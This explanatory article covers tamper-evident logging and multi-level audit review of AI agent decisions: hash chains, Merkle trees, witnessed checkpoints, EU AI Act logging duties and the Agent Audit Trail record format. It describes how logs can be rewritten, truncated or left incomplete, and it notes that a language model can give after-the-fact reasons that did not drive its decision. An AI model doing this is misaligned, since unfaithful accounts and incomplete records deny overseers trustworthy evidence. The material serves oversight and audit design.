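# Tamper-evident logging of AI agent decisions and multi-level audit review

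## What a decision record is and how it is sealed and reviewed

Tamper-evident logging keeps records so that anyone who checks them later can tell whether they have changed. Computer scientists had developed the basic methods by the end of the 1990s for machines that an intruder might take over. Engineers now apply those methods to AI agents, which are language-model programs that act by calling tools. An agent can approve a payment, send an email or change a database with nobody watching, and if someone asks weeks later why it did so, the log is often the only evidence left. Reviewers examine the log in levels, checking first whether the records are genuine, then whether the agent followed the rules, and then whether its decision made sense.

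The basic unit of logging and review is the decision record, a stored entry that shows what an agent decided, on what inputs, under which rule and authority, and when. In an invented example, a wholesaler runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent receives an invoice for 4,000 euros, finds that it matches the purchase order, and approves it. Company policy at the time lets the agent approve invoices of up to 3,000 euros alone and requires it to send larger ones to a manager. The software doesn't enforce that limit, so the payment goes through.

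### Decision, action and effect

The decision here was the agent's choice to approve. The action was the tool call that followed, a request to the payment system with an amount, an account number and a reference. The effect was 4,000 euros leaving the company's bank account. Usually one decision leads to one action and one effect, but not always. The payment system may be down, so the decision has no effect, or the software may retry after a slow reply and pay twice on one decision. An entry that contains only the words "invoice approved" doesn't show which of these cases occurred.

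*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a record with separate fields for the tool call the model proposed, the verdict of any policy check, any human approval, the call that actually ran, and the observable result. Three more fields record the material the agent had retrieved, the versions of the code it was running, and who had delegated the task to it. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning because reasoning text varies between models and versions, raises privacy problems, and may fall under a provider's contractual ban on logging. This choice is defensible for establishing what happened, but it makes the record less useful to anyone who wants to know why.

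Several parties could write the invoice's record. The agent can write its own account, but that account is also model output and may leave things out. The harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, usually writes the log because it handles every call and reply, but it usually belongs to the company whose conduct is in question. A gateway, a separate server that calls pass through on their way to the tools, can record the call but not necessarily what the agent read beforehand. An authorization server also decides whether to allow each call. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one that runs on a separate machine from the agent and adds a row to its log for every login outcome and every tool decision. None of these can confirm that the money arrived, so the bank is the best party to record the payment's effect.

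"Decision" has two meanings in this literature. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), it means a ruling by a policy layer outside the agent. Enforcement layers for network, identity, endpoint and data carry out the ruling, and one evidence record links it to what each layer did. "Decision" can also mean the agent's own choice, such as approving an invoice. A full record needs to include both the ruling and the agent's choice.

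Timing matters too. Suppose the company raises the limit to 5,000 euros on Wednesday. A record that merely points to "the current approval policy" will then make Tuesday's payment look permitted. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, a system that authorizes and records the tool calls of coding agents, deals with this by fixing the policy and the action at the moment of the ruling and writing the record to disk before letting the call proceed. (How well records survive a crash is a separate engineering problem.)

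### Hashes, canonical form and signatures

A hash function takes any string of bytes and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one in these designs, returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives an output that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Anyone who kept the hash of the approval record can therefore hash the record again later and compare the two to see whether the record has changed.

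A hash depends on a record's exact bytes, so two records with the same meaning can have different hashes. JSON, the text format in which most software exchanges data, allows many ways to write the same content. One program may write an invoice as `{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 4000.00}` and another as `{"amount":4000,"currency":"EUR"}`. A canonical form prevents this mismatch by allowing only one way to write each record. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), specifies such a form: no spaces between elements, field names in sorted order, one fixed way of writing each number, and UTF-8 encoding. Under these rules, both versions of the invoice become the second, byte for byte.

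The scheme deliberately leaves Unicode text unchanged. Unicode has two ways to write the "ü" in a supplier name like Müller, so two systems can still encode the same name differently. Very large whole numbers also lose digits unless the program stores them as text. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid JSON for reasons like these and use a binary format with fixed rules.

A worse problem is losing information before the record is hashed. Zhou found that the CATP component for one coding agent joined a command's arguments with spaces. A command with the two arguments "Acme" and "Ltd" would therefore produce the same record and hash as a command with the single argument "Acme Ltd", and sealing the record afterwards cannot recover the difference.

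A hash shows that a record matches an earlier fingerprint, but it doesn't show who made the record. A digital signature does, using a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. The signer computes a short value, the signature, from the record and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. The checker needs to get the public key from a trustworthy source, because a forger can easily attach their own key to a forged record.

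A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed these bytes, but the bytes may be wrong. Zhou tested this with validly signed receipts whose copied fields contradicted the log entry they referred to. The CATP checker accepted five kinds of contradiction because it never compared those fields with the entry. Once Zhou added the comparisons, it rejected the same receipts. In the invoice example, such a contradiction would be a properly signed receipt for "approved" attached to an entry that reads "denied".

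Signing each record separately does not protect the collection either. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft specification for private logs, points out that someone can delete or reorder individually signed records, or add more later, and each record left in the collection will still verify.

### A hash chain by hand

A hash chain ties the records together. Each new hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

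`h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ record_i)`

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two byte strings end to end. Because h₃ is computed using h₂, and h₂ using h₁, the latest hash depends on every record so far and on their order.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The starting hash is 0. We represent the invoice's three records by the invoice amount (4,000), the approval limit in force (3,000), and the amount paid (4,000). The first record gives 31 × 0 + 4,000 = 4,000, which leaves a remainder of 12. The second gives 31 × 12 + 3,000 = 3,372, which leaves 381. The third gives 31 × 381 + 4,000 = 15,811, which leaves 856.

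| Record | Original content | Original hash | Content after a full rewrite | Hash after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice for 4,000 | 12 | Invoice for 4,000 | 12 |
| 2 | Limit 3,000 | 381 | Limit 5,000 | 387 |
| 3 | Paid 4,000 | 856 | Paid 4,000 | 45 |

Suppose someone changes the limit in record 2 from 3,000 to 5,000 to make Tuesday's payment look permitted. A checker recomputes 31 × 12 + 5,000 = 5,372, which leaves 387. The log still holds 381, so the check fails at record 2. The editor could overwrite 381 with 387, but the check would then fail at record 3, where the recomputed value is 45 and the log holds 856.

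The editor can overwrite that as well. Record 3 is the last record, so the rewritten chain of 12, 387 and 45 passes every check. Even if a million records followed, an ordinary computer could recompute their hashes in seconds. Signatures do not help if the editor owns the log and holds the signing key. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges that while one administrator controls both the log and the checker, its chain exposes accidental changes and tampering by outsiders but not a rewrite by that administrator.

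(The toy has a flaw that a real hash function must not have. A limit of 3,997 also gives 381, so an editor could make that change without touching any hash at all.)

### Checkpoints

Anyone else who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect that the owner has rewritten the log. If the company's auditor noted "three records, last hash 856" on Tuesday evening, the rewritten log's last hash, 45, will not match, and the auditor will know the log was changed. Such a note, signed by the log's owner, is called a checkpoint. It contains nothing about the invoice and takes up a few dozen bytes plus a signature, so a company can hand it out freely.

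A checkpoint's value as evidence depends on who holds it. Mih defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that receives checkpoints, checks that each one extends the last, and keeps or countersigns them. Mih's draft treats a witness run by the operator as a replica with no evidential value. An owner could keep two versions of the log, one with the 3,000 limit and one with 5,000, and issue a consistent series of checkpoints for each. A witness will notice a switch between versions only if it compares the new checkpoint with the last one it accepted itself. Different witnesses could still hold checkpoints from different versions, so they also need to compare checkpoints with each other.

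If two companies cannot agree on a witness, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose putting the summary hash on a public blockchain. They put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events, with one summary for every 100 events. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. That seems right, and this setup is much simpler.

### Logs that have lost their end

If someone deletes record 3, the payment, from the original chain, what remains is 12 and 381, which still verifies. A chain cut off at any point is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* notes, so a shortened log looks just like one that was always short. Cryptographers call this the truncation attack, a name that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) credits to Ma and Tsudik. It suits a wrongdoer because it removes the newest entries, which cover what just happened.

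A checkpoint can reveal deletions only among the entries it covers. Zhou tested this with an agent log of 600 entries and a checkpoint, held by an outside party, that covered the first 400. The checkpoint exposed the loss when Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, but it still matched when Zhou cut the log to 550. Entries added since the last externally held checkpoint are therefore unprotected, and a failed upload prolongs the gap. For this reason, Mih's draft requires operators who publish checkpoints to declare a maximum interval between them, so that a late checkpoint counts as a warning. It also forbids any claim that entries after the latest witnessed checkpoint have been witnessed.

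Records that were never written are harder to detect. If the harness never logged the payment, the chain has no gap and no broken hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states formally that leaving out a forbidden action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint over them, so both still verify. Completeness, which means that the log contains every event it should, has to be established another way, such as by having a second writer outside the company keep its own record of the same events.

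### Merkle trees

Adding a record to a chain takes little work, but checking the chain can take a lot. To prove that the invoice approval is in a chain with a given latest hash, the owner has to supply every later record or its hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) calculates that for a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event belongs to it would take about 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. The structure proposed in the paper needs about 3 kilobytes.

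That structure is a form of Merkle tree. The log's owner hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process on the results until one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every record, as the last hash in a chain does, but a proof needs only one hash for each level of the tree. Each level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so 20 levels can hold 1,048,576. A proof in a log of a million records therefore takes about 20 hashes, which is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes with SHA-256. Two million records would need one more hash.

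*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an example of a tree with seven records. Suppose the invoice approval is the fourth. The owner gives the auditor the approval and three hashes: one for the third record, one covering the first two records, and one covering the last three. The auditor hashes the approval and combines the result with the third record's hash to get the hash of that pair. Combining this with the hash of the first pair gives a hash for records one to four, and combining that with the hash of the last three gives the root. If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, the auditor knows, without reading any other record, that the approval is in the log, unchanged and in fourth place.

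The owner can also use the tree to prove that earlier records have not changed as the log has grown. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log held four records, and it now holds seven. The owner supplies the single hash that covers the last three. If hashing the old root together with that hash gives the new root, the first four records have not changed.

A checkpoint in a tree-based log is small. The example in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses, consists of the log's name, the number of records (20,852,163), the root hash, the log's signature and a witness's signature. Logging this way also adds little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system, though on synthetic workloads.

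### Where the methods came from

These ideas are much older than agents, and over time designs have mostly required less trust in the log's keeper. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) considers a machine that is trustworthy until an attacker captures it. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the mechanism. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday finds Wednesday's key but cannot reverse the hash to get Tuesday's, and so cannot forge Tuesday's entries.

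Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that their scheme cannot protect entries written after an attacker captures the machine, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography can reveal deletions but cannot prevent them, so they recommended write-once disks or a paper printout for that purpose. They also noted that if a fast, reliable line to a trusted machine exists, it is simpler to send each entry there at once. The scheme guards against a thief, but in the invoice example, a company that kept the starting key could regenerate every later key and rewrite its own past entries.

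Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the logger starts out honest and relied only on auditors' demands to constrain it. They conclude that tamper evidence requires auditing as well as a data structure, because if it is known in advance that nobody will check a given checkpoint, the logger can alter the events it covers without being detected. At least one auditor has to be honest, and auditors have to exchange the checkpoints they receive.

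Certificate Transparency applied the idea across the web. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates, and obtained false ones. Public logs of all certificates let site owners spot any they never requested. Google's Chrome browser has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially Crosby and Wallach's and concede that a dishonest log operator can still show different clients different versions of the log.

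An agent's log differs from these because it can contain records, such as invoices, that a company will not publish. Mih's draft keeps the entries inside the company and sends out only the checkpoints. *aiAuthZ* lets the operator erase the encrypted contents of old rows. The chain still verifies afterward because it covers only fingerprints of those contents.

### Three reviews of one invoice

In an integrity review, the reviewer checks whether the records are authentic, unaltered and complete. For the invoice, a program recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures against a public key obtained independently, and compares the log with a checkpoint held outside the company. These checks detect altered records, and truncation of any entries the checkpoint covers. To check completeness, the reviewer needs another source, such as the bank statement, because every payment on it should have an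 approval in the log.

Compliance review checks whether the recorded actions met a stated law, rule or policy. The agent approved 4,000 euros alone when the limit was 3,000, so the approval broke company policy. This finding depends on the accuracy of the second record. In the rewritten chain the limit is 5,000, so a compliance reviewer who skipped the integrity check would pass the payment. The opposite error is also possible, because a proper payment looks like a breach if the entry for a manager's sign-off is missing.

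In a reasonableness review, reviewers judge whether the decision was sensible given what the agent could know at the time. Suppose the limit really had been 5,000 euros, so the approval was within policy. Suppose also that the invoice gave a new bank account, announced the day before in an email from an unfamiliar address. A careful clerk would have phoned the supplier. Whether the agent should have held the payment depends on whether it could see that email on Tuesday morning. A fraud warning from the bank on Thursday does not count against the agent, because it came after the decision.

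This last review depends on the other two. If someone has removed the email from the record of the agent's inputs, a careless approval looks sound, and even a reviewer with good judgment can't correct for it. The reviewer also has to know which rules the agent had to follow. If company policy required it to pay every invoice that matched a purchase order, whatever the account number, the agent had little room for judgment, and the complaint should go to whoever wrote the policy.

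## What European law and the logging standards require

A compliance reviewer needs a stated rule to check records against, and some rules cover the records themselves. The most important of these in Europe is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It requires companies that make certain AI systems to build in automatic logging, and requires both makers and users to keep the logs. Most of the technical detail will come from two standards still in preparation, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1.

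### Which agents the Act covers

The Act has no separate category for agents. Its logging duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems, and a system usually falls into that class because of how it is used. Article 6 covers AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It also covers systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

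The wholesaler's invoice agent is therefore almost certainly outside the logging rules, because paying suppliers isn't on the list in Annex III. The same software would be covered if the wholesaler used it to screen job applicants. A bank's agent that assesses whether a person can afford a loan is also covered. Annex III's entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

An agent used for a listed purpose can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it does only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting incoming applications by type. Under Article 6(3), this exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which probably includes most agents that rank applicants or borrowers. The company that makes the agent assesses for itself whether the exemption applies and has to document that assessment.

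General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because the same assistant can book travel and shortlist job candidates. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties, including logging. This could apply to employers who don't think of themselves as AI developers.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, nobody has yet had to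 comply with the logging duty.

### What Article 12 asks for

Article 12 is short. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives its first paragraph, under which high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The second paragraph, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, requires the logging to capture events relevant to three purposes:

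- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change after sale that affects its compliance or its intended purpose
- helping the maker monitor the system's performance after sale
- helping the company that uses the system monitor its operation

This rule sets out what the product must be able to do but doesn't list the fields to log, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* likewise notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. For a hiring agent, a sudden fall in the share of women it shortlists would be relevant to identifying a risk, so the agent's logging would have to make that fall visible. Whether it must also store the arguments of every tool call, or the version of the selection policy in force that day, depends on how much traceability is "appropriate to the intended purpose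 of the system". There is a good case that a hiring agent must store these, but the provider has to make that judgment.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

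Who controls the logs depends largely on where the harness runs. A recruitment agency that runs a hiring agent on its own servers will usually hold them. If it rents the agent as an online service, the provider may hold most of them, and the agency may have only what it can export. Neither article requires a second party to keep its own log, so the email host that delivers the agent's rejection letters has no duty under them to record what was sent and when, though it may have the best independent record.

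Six months can be too short. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant in January 2028 and she learns in September that it turned down many similar candidates. If six months was an appropriate period, the company may have lawfully deleted the logs by August. It would have to defend that choice, which looks difficult for a hiring system because discrimination often comes to light slowly. The draft of prEN 18229-1 would add a firmer rule for foreseeable harms that are irreversible, requiring logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

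### What a reviewer can take from Article 14

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. A reviewer can use these requirements to check whether a person could have stopped a bad decision by the hiring agent, for example by asking whether the recruiter could see what the score was based on and could reverse it. If the log shows that the rejection email was sent two seconds after the score appeared, nobody had a real chance to reverse the decision.

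However, Article 14 concerns design and doesn't require a log entry each time a person approves, overrides or ignores an output. Article 12 requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which is recognizing people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the minimum contents of those logs: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

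*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't meet Article 12's requirements when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The point about failures is good, since a log entry reading "approved by J. Weber" doesn't show whether Weber read anything. The paper's interpretation of the law is more doubtful, because Article 12 mentions human reviewers only for biometric systems.

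### Does the Act require tamper-evident logs?

Companies that sell sealed logs often present them as legally required. OriginStamp argues that "traceability" in the Act implies that someone can follow the records backward through time, and that traceability without integrity is legally meaningless. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* proposes hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures to satisfy the article, and the Agent Audit Trail draft also claims to meet it.

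Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident. The words "tamper", "integrity", "hash" and "signature" do not appear in Articles 12, 19 or 26(6). A provider could satisfy the literal wording by writing plain entries to an ordinary database and keeping them for the required period.

The vendors are right that a log someone has quietly rewritten can't help anyone identify risks. The draft of prEN 18229-1 partly supports them, because it defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning from its logs, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires accurate logs, which access controls and backups can also provide if outsiders trust the company that runs them. It doesn't necessarily require logs that can prove their accuracy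 to an outsider who distrusts the company, which is the purpose of a checkpoint held elsewhere.

Article 15, on cybersecurity, comes closer to requiring tamper-evident logs. High-risk systems have to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and a log store that any intruder could edit might count as a weakness. But the log's owner isn't an unauthorized third party, and a hash chain alone doesn't reveal whether the owner has rewritten the log.

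The Act relies on penalties to deal with a dishonest owner. Under Article 21, a national authority can demand a provider's logs. Article 99 sets fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide annual turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The authority would still have to discover that the log was false, and the logging articles give it no technical way to do so. Sealing is therefore a sensible way for a company to show that its logs are genuine, but Article 12 does not require it.

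### How the two standards divide the work

Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. A harmonized standard is one prepared at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO, the international standards body, develops the technical specification for logging, and CEN, the European committee, builds on it and adds the annex that links it to the Act. This split follows a 1991 agreement between the two bodies that aims to avoid duplicate work.

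A provider will need both ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft lists the international standard as a normative reference, so some or all of the standard's content becomes part of the draft's requirements.

The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note extends this to an expected change that does not occur. The note is useful for agents because, in the invoice example, the manager's missing sign-off would be an event. The software could then record "no approval received" instead of leaving a reviewer to find a gap. The draft's examples of events include sensor readings, processor use, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality, but no tool calls, so they suit industrial systems better than agents.

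CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, fits agents somewhat better. It lists decisions, such as approving a transaction, among the things a log can contain. A typical entry has a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. No named component holds the rule applied or the authority behind the decision, though a company could put both in the data.

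This draft requires the organization to consider risk when it determines which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log, and to justify its criteria in the technical documentation. A compliance reviewer can check that justification. For example, if a hiring agent's provider chose not to log rejected applications, the documentation should contain the reason. The weakness is that the party under review chooses what to log, and does so early. According to the draft's own introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The European draft has a clause on continual reassessment that may help.

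A later clause of ISO/IEC 24970 covers triggers, the events that make the system write a log entry. Its headings include software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, model drift and human oversight. According to VDE's summary of the same draft, the required information centers on errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation. If an agent wrongly approves an invoice while the system is working normally, there is no error code, so the approval would have to be logged some other way, perhaps as the outcome of a user request.

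The draft recommends, but does not require, that entries follow the order of events where technically feasible. The order matters when a reviewer asks what an agent had read before it acted.

Under the standard, an organization "shall" identify its requirements for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of logs, and logging "can" include checks that the data is accurate, complete and free of tampering. In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "can" marks a possibility. A company could therefore identify its requirements, conclude that access controls are enough, and conform without using any hashes. VDE's summary also describes rules on who may read, write or delete logs, so the standard allows some people to have permission to delete them.

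The technical documentation must also specify how the AI system handles failures, such as what it does if the log's memory overloads. The provider chooses between fail-open and fail-closed, but a reviewer should be able to find that choice in the documentation.

The European draft has its own clause on log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy. According to the table of contents, that clause starts on the same page as both the clause on storage and retention and the list of events to log, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed sealing scheme, although it could refer to one elsewhere.

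The free previews of both drafts omit many of the clauses that matter most for evidence. The ISO/IEC 24970 preview ends in clause 6.2, on timestamps, and the prEN 18229-1 preview ends partway through the table of traceability levels in clause 5.2.2.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | prEN 18229-1, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Events and entries | 5.1 and 5.4, free | 3.2.7 and 5.1, free |
| Choosing events | 5.7.2 and 6.1, free; triggers in 7, purchase only | 5.3 and 5.5, purchase only |
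| Required information | 8, purchase only | 5.5 and 5.6, purchase only |
| Storage and retention | 9, purchase only | 5.2.2, partly free; 5.4.2, purchase only |
| Log protection | 5.7.1, free; access rules in 9, purchase only | 5.4.3, purchase only |
| Link to the AI Act | None listed in the contents | Annex ZA, purchase only |

The German edition of prEN 18229-1 starts at 90.50 euros, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A provider can easily afford this, but it is an obstacle for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the log should have contained.

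### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Neither logging standard yet gives a provider the presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, so its wording may differ from the 2025 draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still shows the German edition as planned.

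prEN 18229-1 is further behind. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and others comment on a draft, opened on 28 May 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards body, gives 27 July as the closing date. The catalog entries for the two drafts project publication on 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

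If those dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the finished texts before the duty begins. But the standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The update lists only one harmonized AI Act standard as published, on quality management, with the rest still under development.

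CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure to save time, the two bodies can skip the final vote on a draft after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If prEN 18229-1 is handled this way, an objection that its log-protection clause is too weak would not change the first edition.

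### Recording events and giving reasons

A complete event log may still not explain a decision to the person it affects. American credit law requires such an explanation directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, though the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

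Suppose a lender's agent refuses a loan. The log shows that the application arrived at 10:02, that a scoring tool returned 580, that the cutoff was 620, and that the agent declined and sent a letter. This is a good event log, and it might well satisfy Article 12. But it fails as a statement of reasons, because Regulation B excludes answers like "score below 620". The lender has to identify what lowered the score, for example that the applicant's income was too low for the amount requested and that she had been in her job for only four months.

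A letter can also give specific reasons that no record supports. This is a serious danger with language models, because a model asked afterward to explain a refusal will produce a fluent reason whether or not that reason affected the decision. Anyone checking the letter needs the inputs and tool results from the time of the decision. Regulation B helps by requiring lenders to keep each consumer credit application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That is more than four times the AI Act's minimum, but the regulation doesn't require lenders to seal these records.

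The AI Act also contains a duty to give reasons, separate from its logging articles. Article 86 covers decisions based on most kinds of Annex III system. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 12 does not require the logs to contain the information needed for that explanation, so a deployer could keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to explain truthfully why its agent turned someone down.

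## The Agent Audit Trail draft: a common record format

Neither Article 12 nor the free parts of the two standards set out the exact fields of an agent's log, so two companies could both comply and still keep records that no single program can read. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

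The draft is changing quickly. Revision 00 dates from 29 March 2026 and revision 01 from 19 August, and *No Decision Without a Record* cites a revision 11 from November. This section describes the format in revision 01, so some details may have changed since.

### One record in two forms

Each record is a JSON object with twelve required fields and any number of optional ones. For the wholesaler's invoice, the record of the agent's approval might look like this (the values are invented and the hashes shortened):

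```json
{
  "record_id": "5b0f6c1e-7a42-4d38-9c55-2e81d0a94f13",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-10T09:14:07.210Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:invoices.wholesaler.example",
  "agent_version": "1.4.0",
  "session_id": "c92d7e40-13ab-4f6e-8b07-6a5d1f3e2c98",
  "action_type": "decision",
  "action_detail": {
    "decision_type": "approve",
    "policy_ref": "invoice-approval-v7"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L1",
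  "record_phase": "pre_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "e1a83f52-60d9-4b1c-a7f4-90c2b8d6e735",
  "prev_hash": "3fa19c04...",
  "input_hash": "b07c52e8..."
}
```

A plain version for a human reviewer would read:

> On 10 November 2026 at 09:14 UTC, version 1.4.0 of the wholesaler's invoice agent recorded that it had decided to approve something under version 7 of the invoice approval policy. The agent marked the record as written before it acted. The record does not show what the agent approved, the amount, the reason, or whether a payment followed.

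"Something" is the right word here. None of the required fields holds the supplier, the invoice number or the amount.

For human review, the draft offers an export to CSV, a plain format that spreadsheets can read, but no prose version of the records. The export omits most optional fields and still has one column of raw JSON, so Sharif forbids companies from treating the CSV file as the authoritative record.

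A company that wants sentences like the ones above should generate them from a fixed template. A template turns the same field into the same words every time, so a reviewer can trace each phrase to the field it came from. A language model would write more smoothly, but it might add a plausible reason that isn't in the record, the same danger as with a lender's refusal letters. The JSON remains the sealed version, and anyone can regenerate the sentences from it.

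### What the fields tell a reviewer

Two fields identify the agent. One holds an identifier that should survive restarts, and the other holds the version of the agent's software. The name of the language model is optional, so if the provider replaces the model on Wednesday and the wholesaler changes nothing else, Tuesday's and Wednesday's records can look the same even though different models made the decisions.

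The action type is one of seven: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation to another agent, escalation to a person or higher authority, error, and lifecycle events such as starting and stopping. Because decisions are recorded separately from tool calls, a reviewer can see that the agent approved an invoice even if the payment system was down. But the only detail a decision record must include about the decision is its kind, such as "approve" or "reject". The policy reference is optional, so a record can conform to the draft and still omit the rule that a compliance reviewer would look for first.

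The outcome field can be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. "Success" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. It means the action worked if the record was written after the action, but only that the action was permitted if the record was written beforehand. The approval above has the outcome "success" even though the money may never have left the bank. A template therefore has to use this field together with the one that shows when the record was written.

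For denied actions, a company can add reasons from a list of nine codes, such as a sanctions list match or a revoked identity. None of the nine covers a spending limit, which must be one of the most common reasons to block a payment. Companies may invent their own codes, and Sharif gives `ACME_LIMIT_EXCEEDED` as an example. Two companies will probably invent different codes for the same reason, which is the problem a common format should solve.

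The trust level, from L0 to L4, describes how far an agent's identity has been verified. At L0 nobody has verified it. At L1, as in the example, the agent has a key pair that no outside authority vouches for. At L4 both sides have verified each other, check for revoked identities and monitor continuously. Sharif writes in the draft's legal section that trust levels document how autonomously an agent operated, but their definitions do not measure autonomy. They also do not measure whether the agent's decisions are sound, so an L4 agent can still approve bad invoices.

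The session identifier groups the records of one piece of work, from a start record to a closing one. An optional field shows which component wrote the record, and the draft treats a record without it as the agent's own account. Agents at L0 and L1 may write their own records. From L2 upward, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write them, and argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That argument holds if the concern is that the agent might tamper with the records. But in the draft's worked example, the agent and the gateway both belong to a company called Acme, which may well have an incentive to omit or alter records itself.

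### How the records link together

To link two records, a program first puts the earlier one into canonical JSON. The approval then becomes a single line without spaces, with its fields in sorted order:

`{"action_detail":{"decision_type":"approve","policy_ref":"invoice-approval-v7"},"action_type":"decision","agent_id":...`

The program hashes that line with SHA-256 and writes the result, as 64 hexadecimal characters, into the `prev_hash` field of the next record:

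`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`

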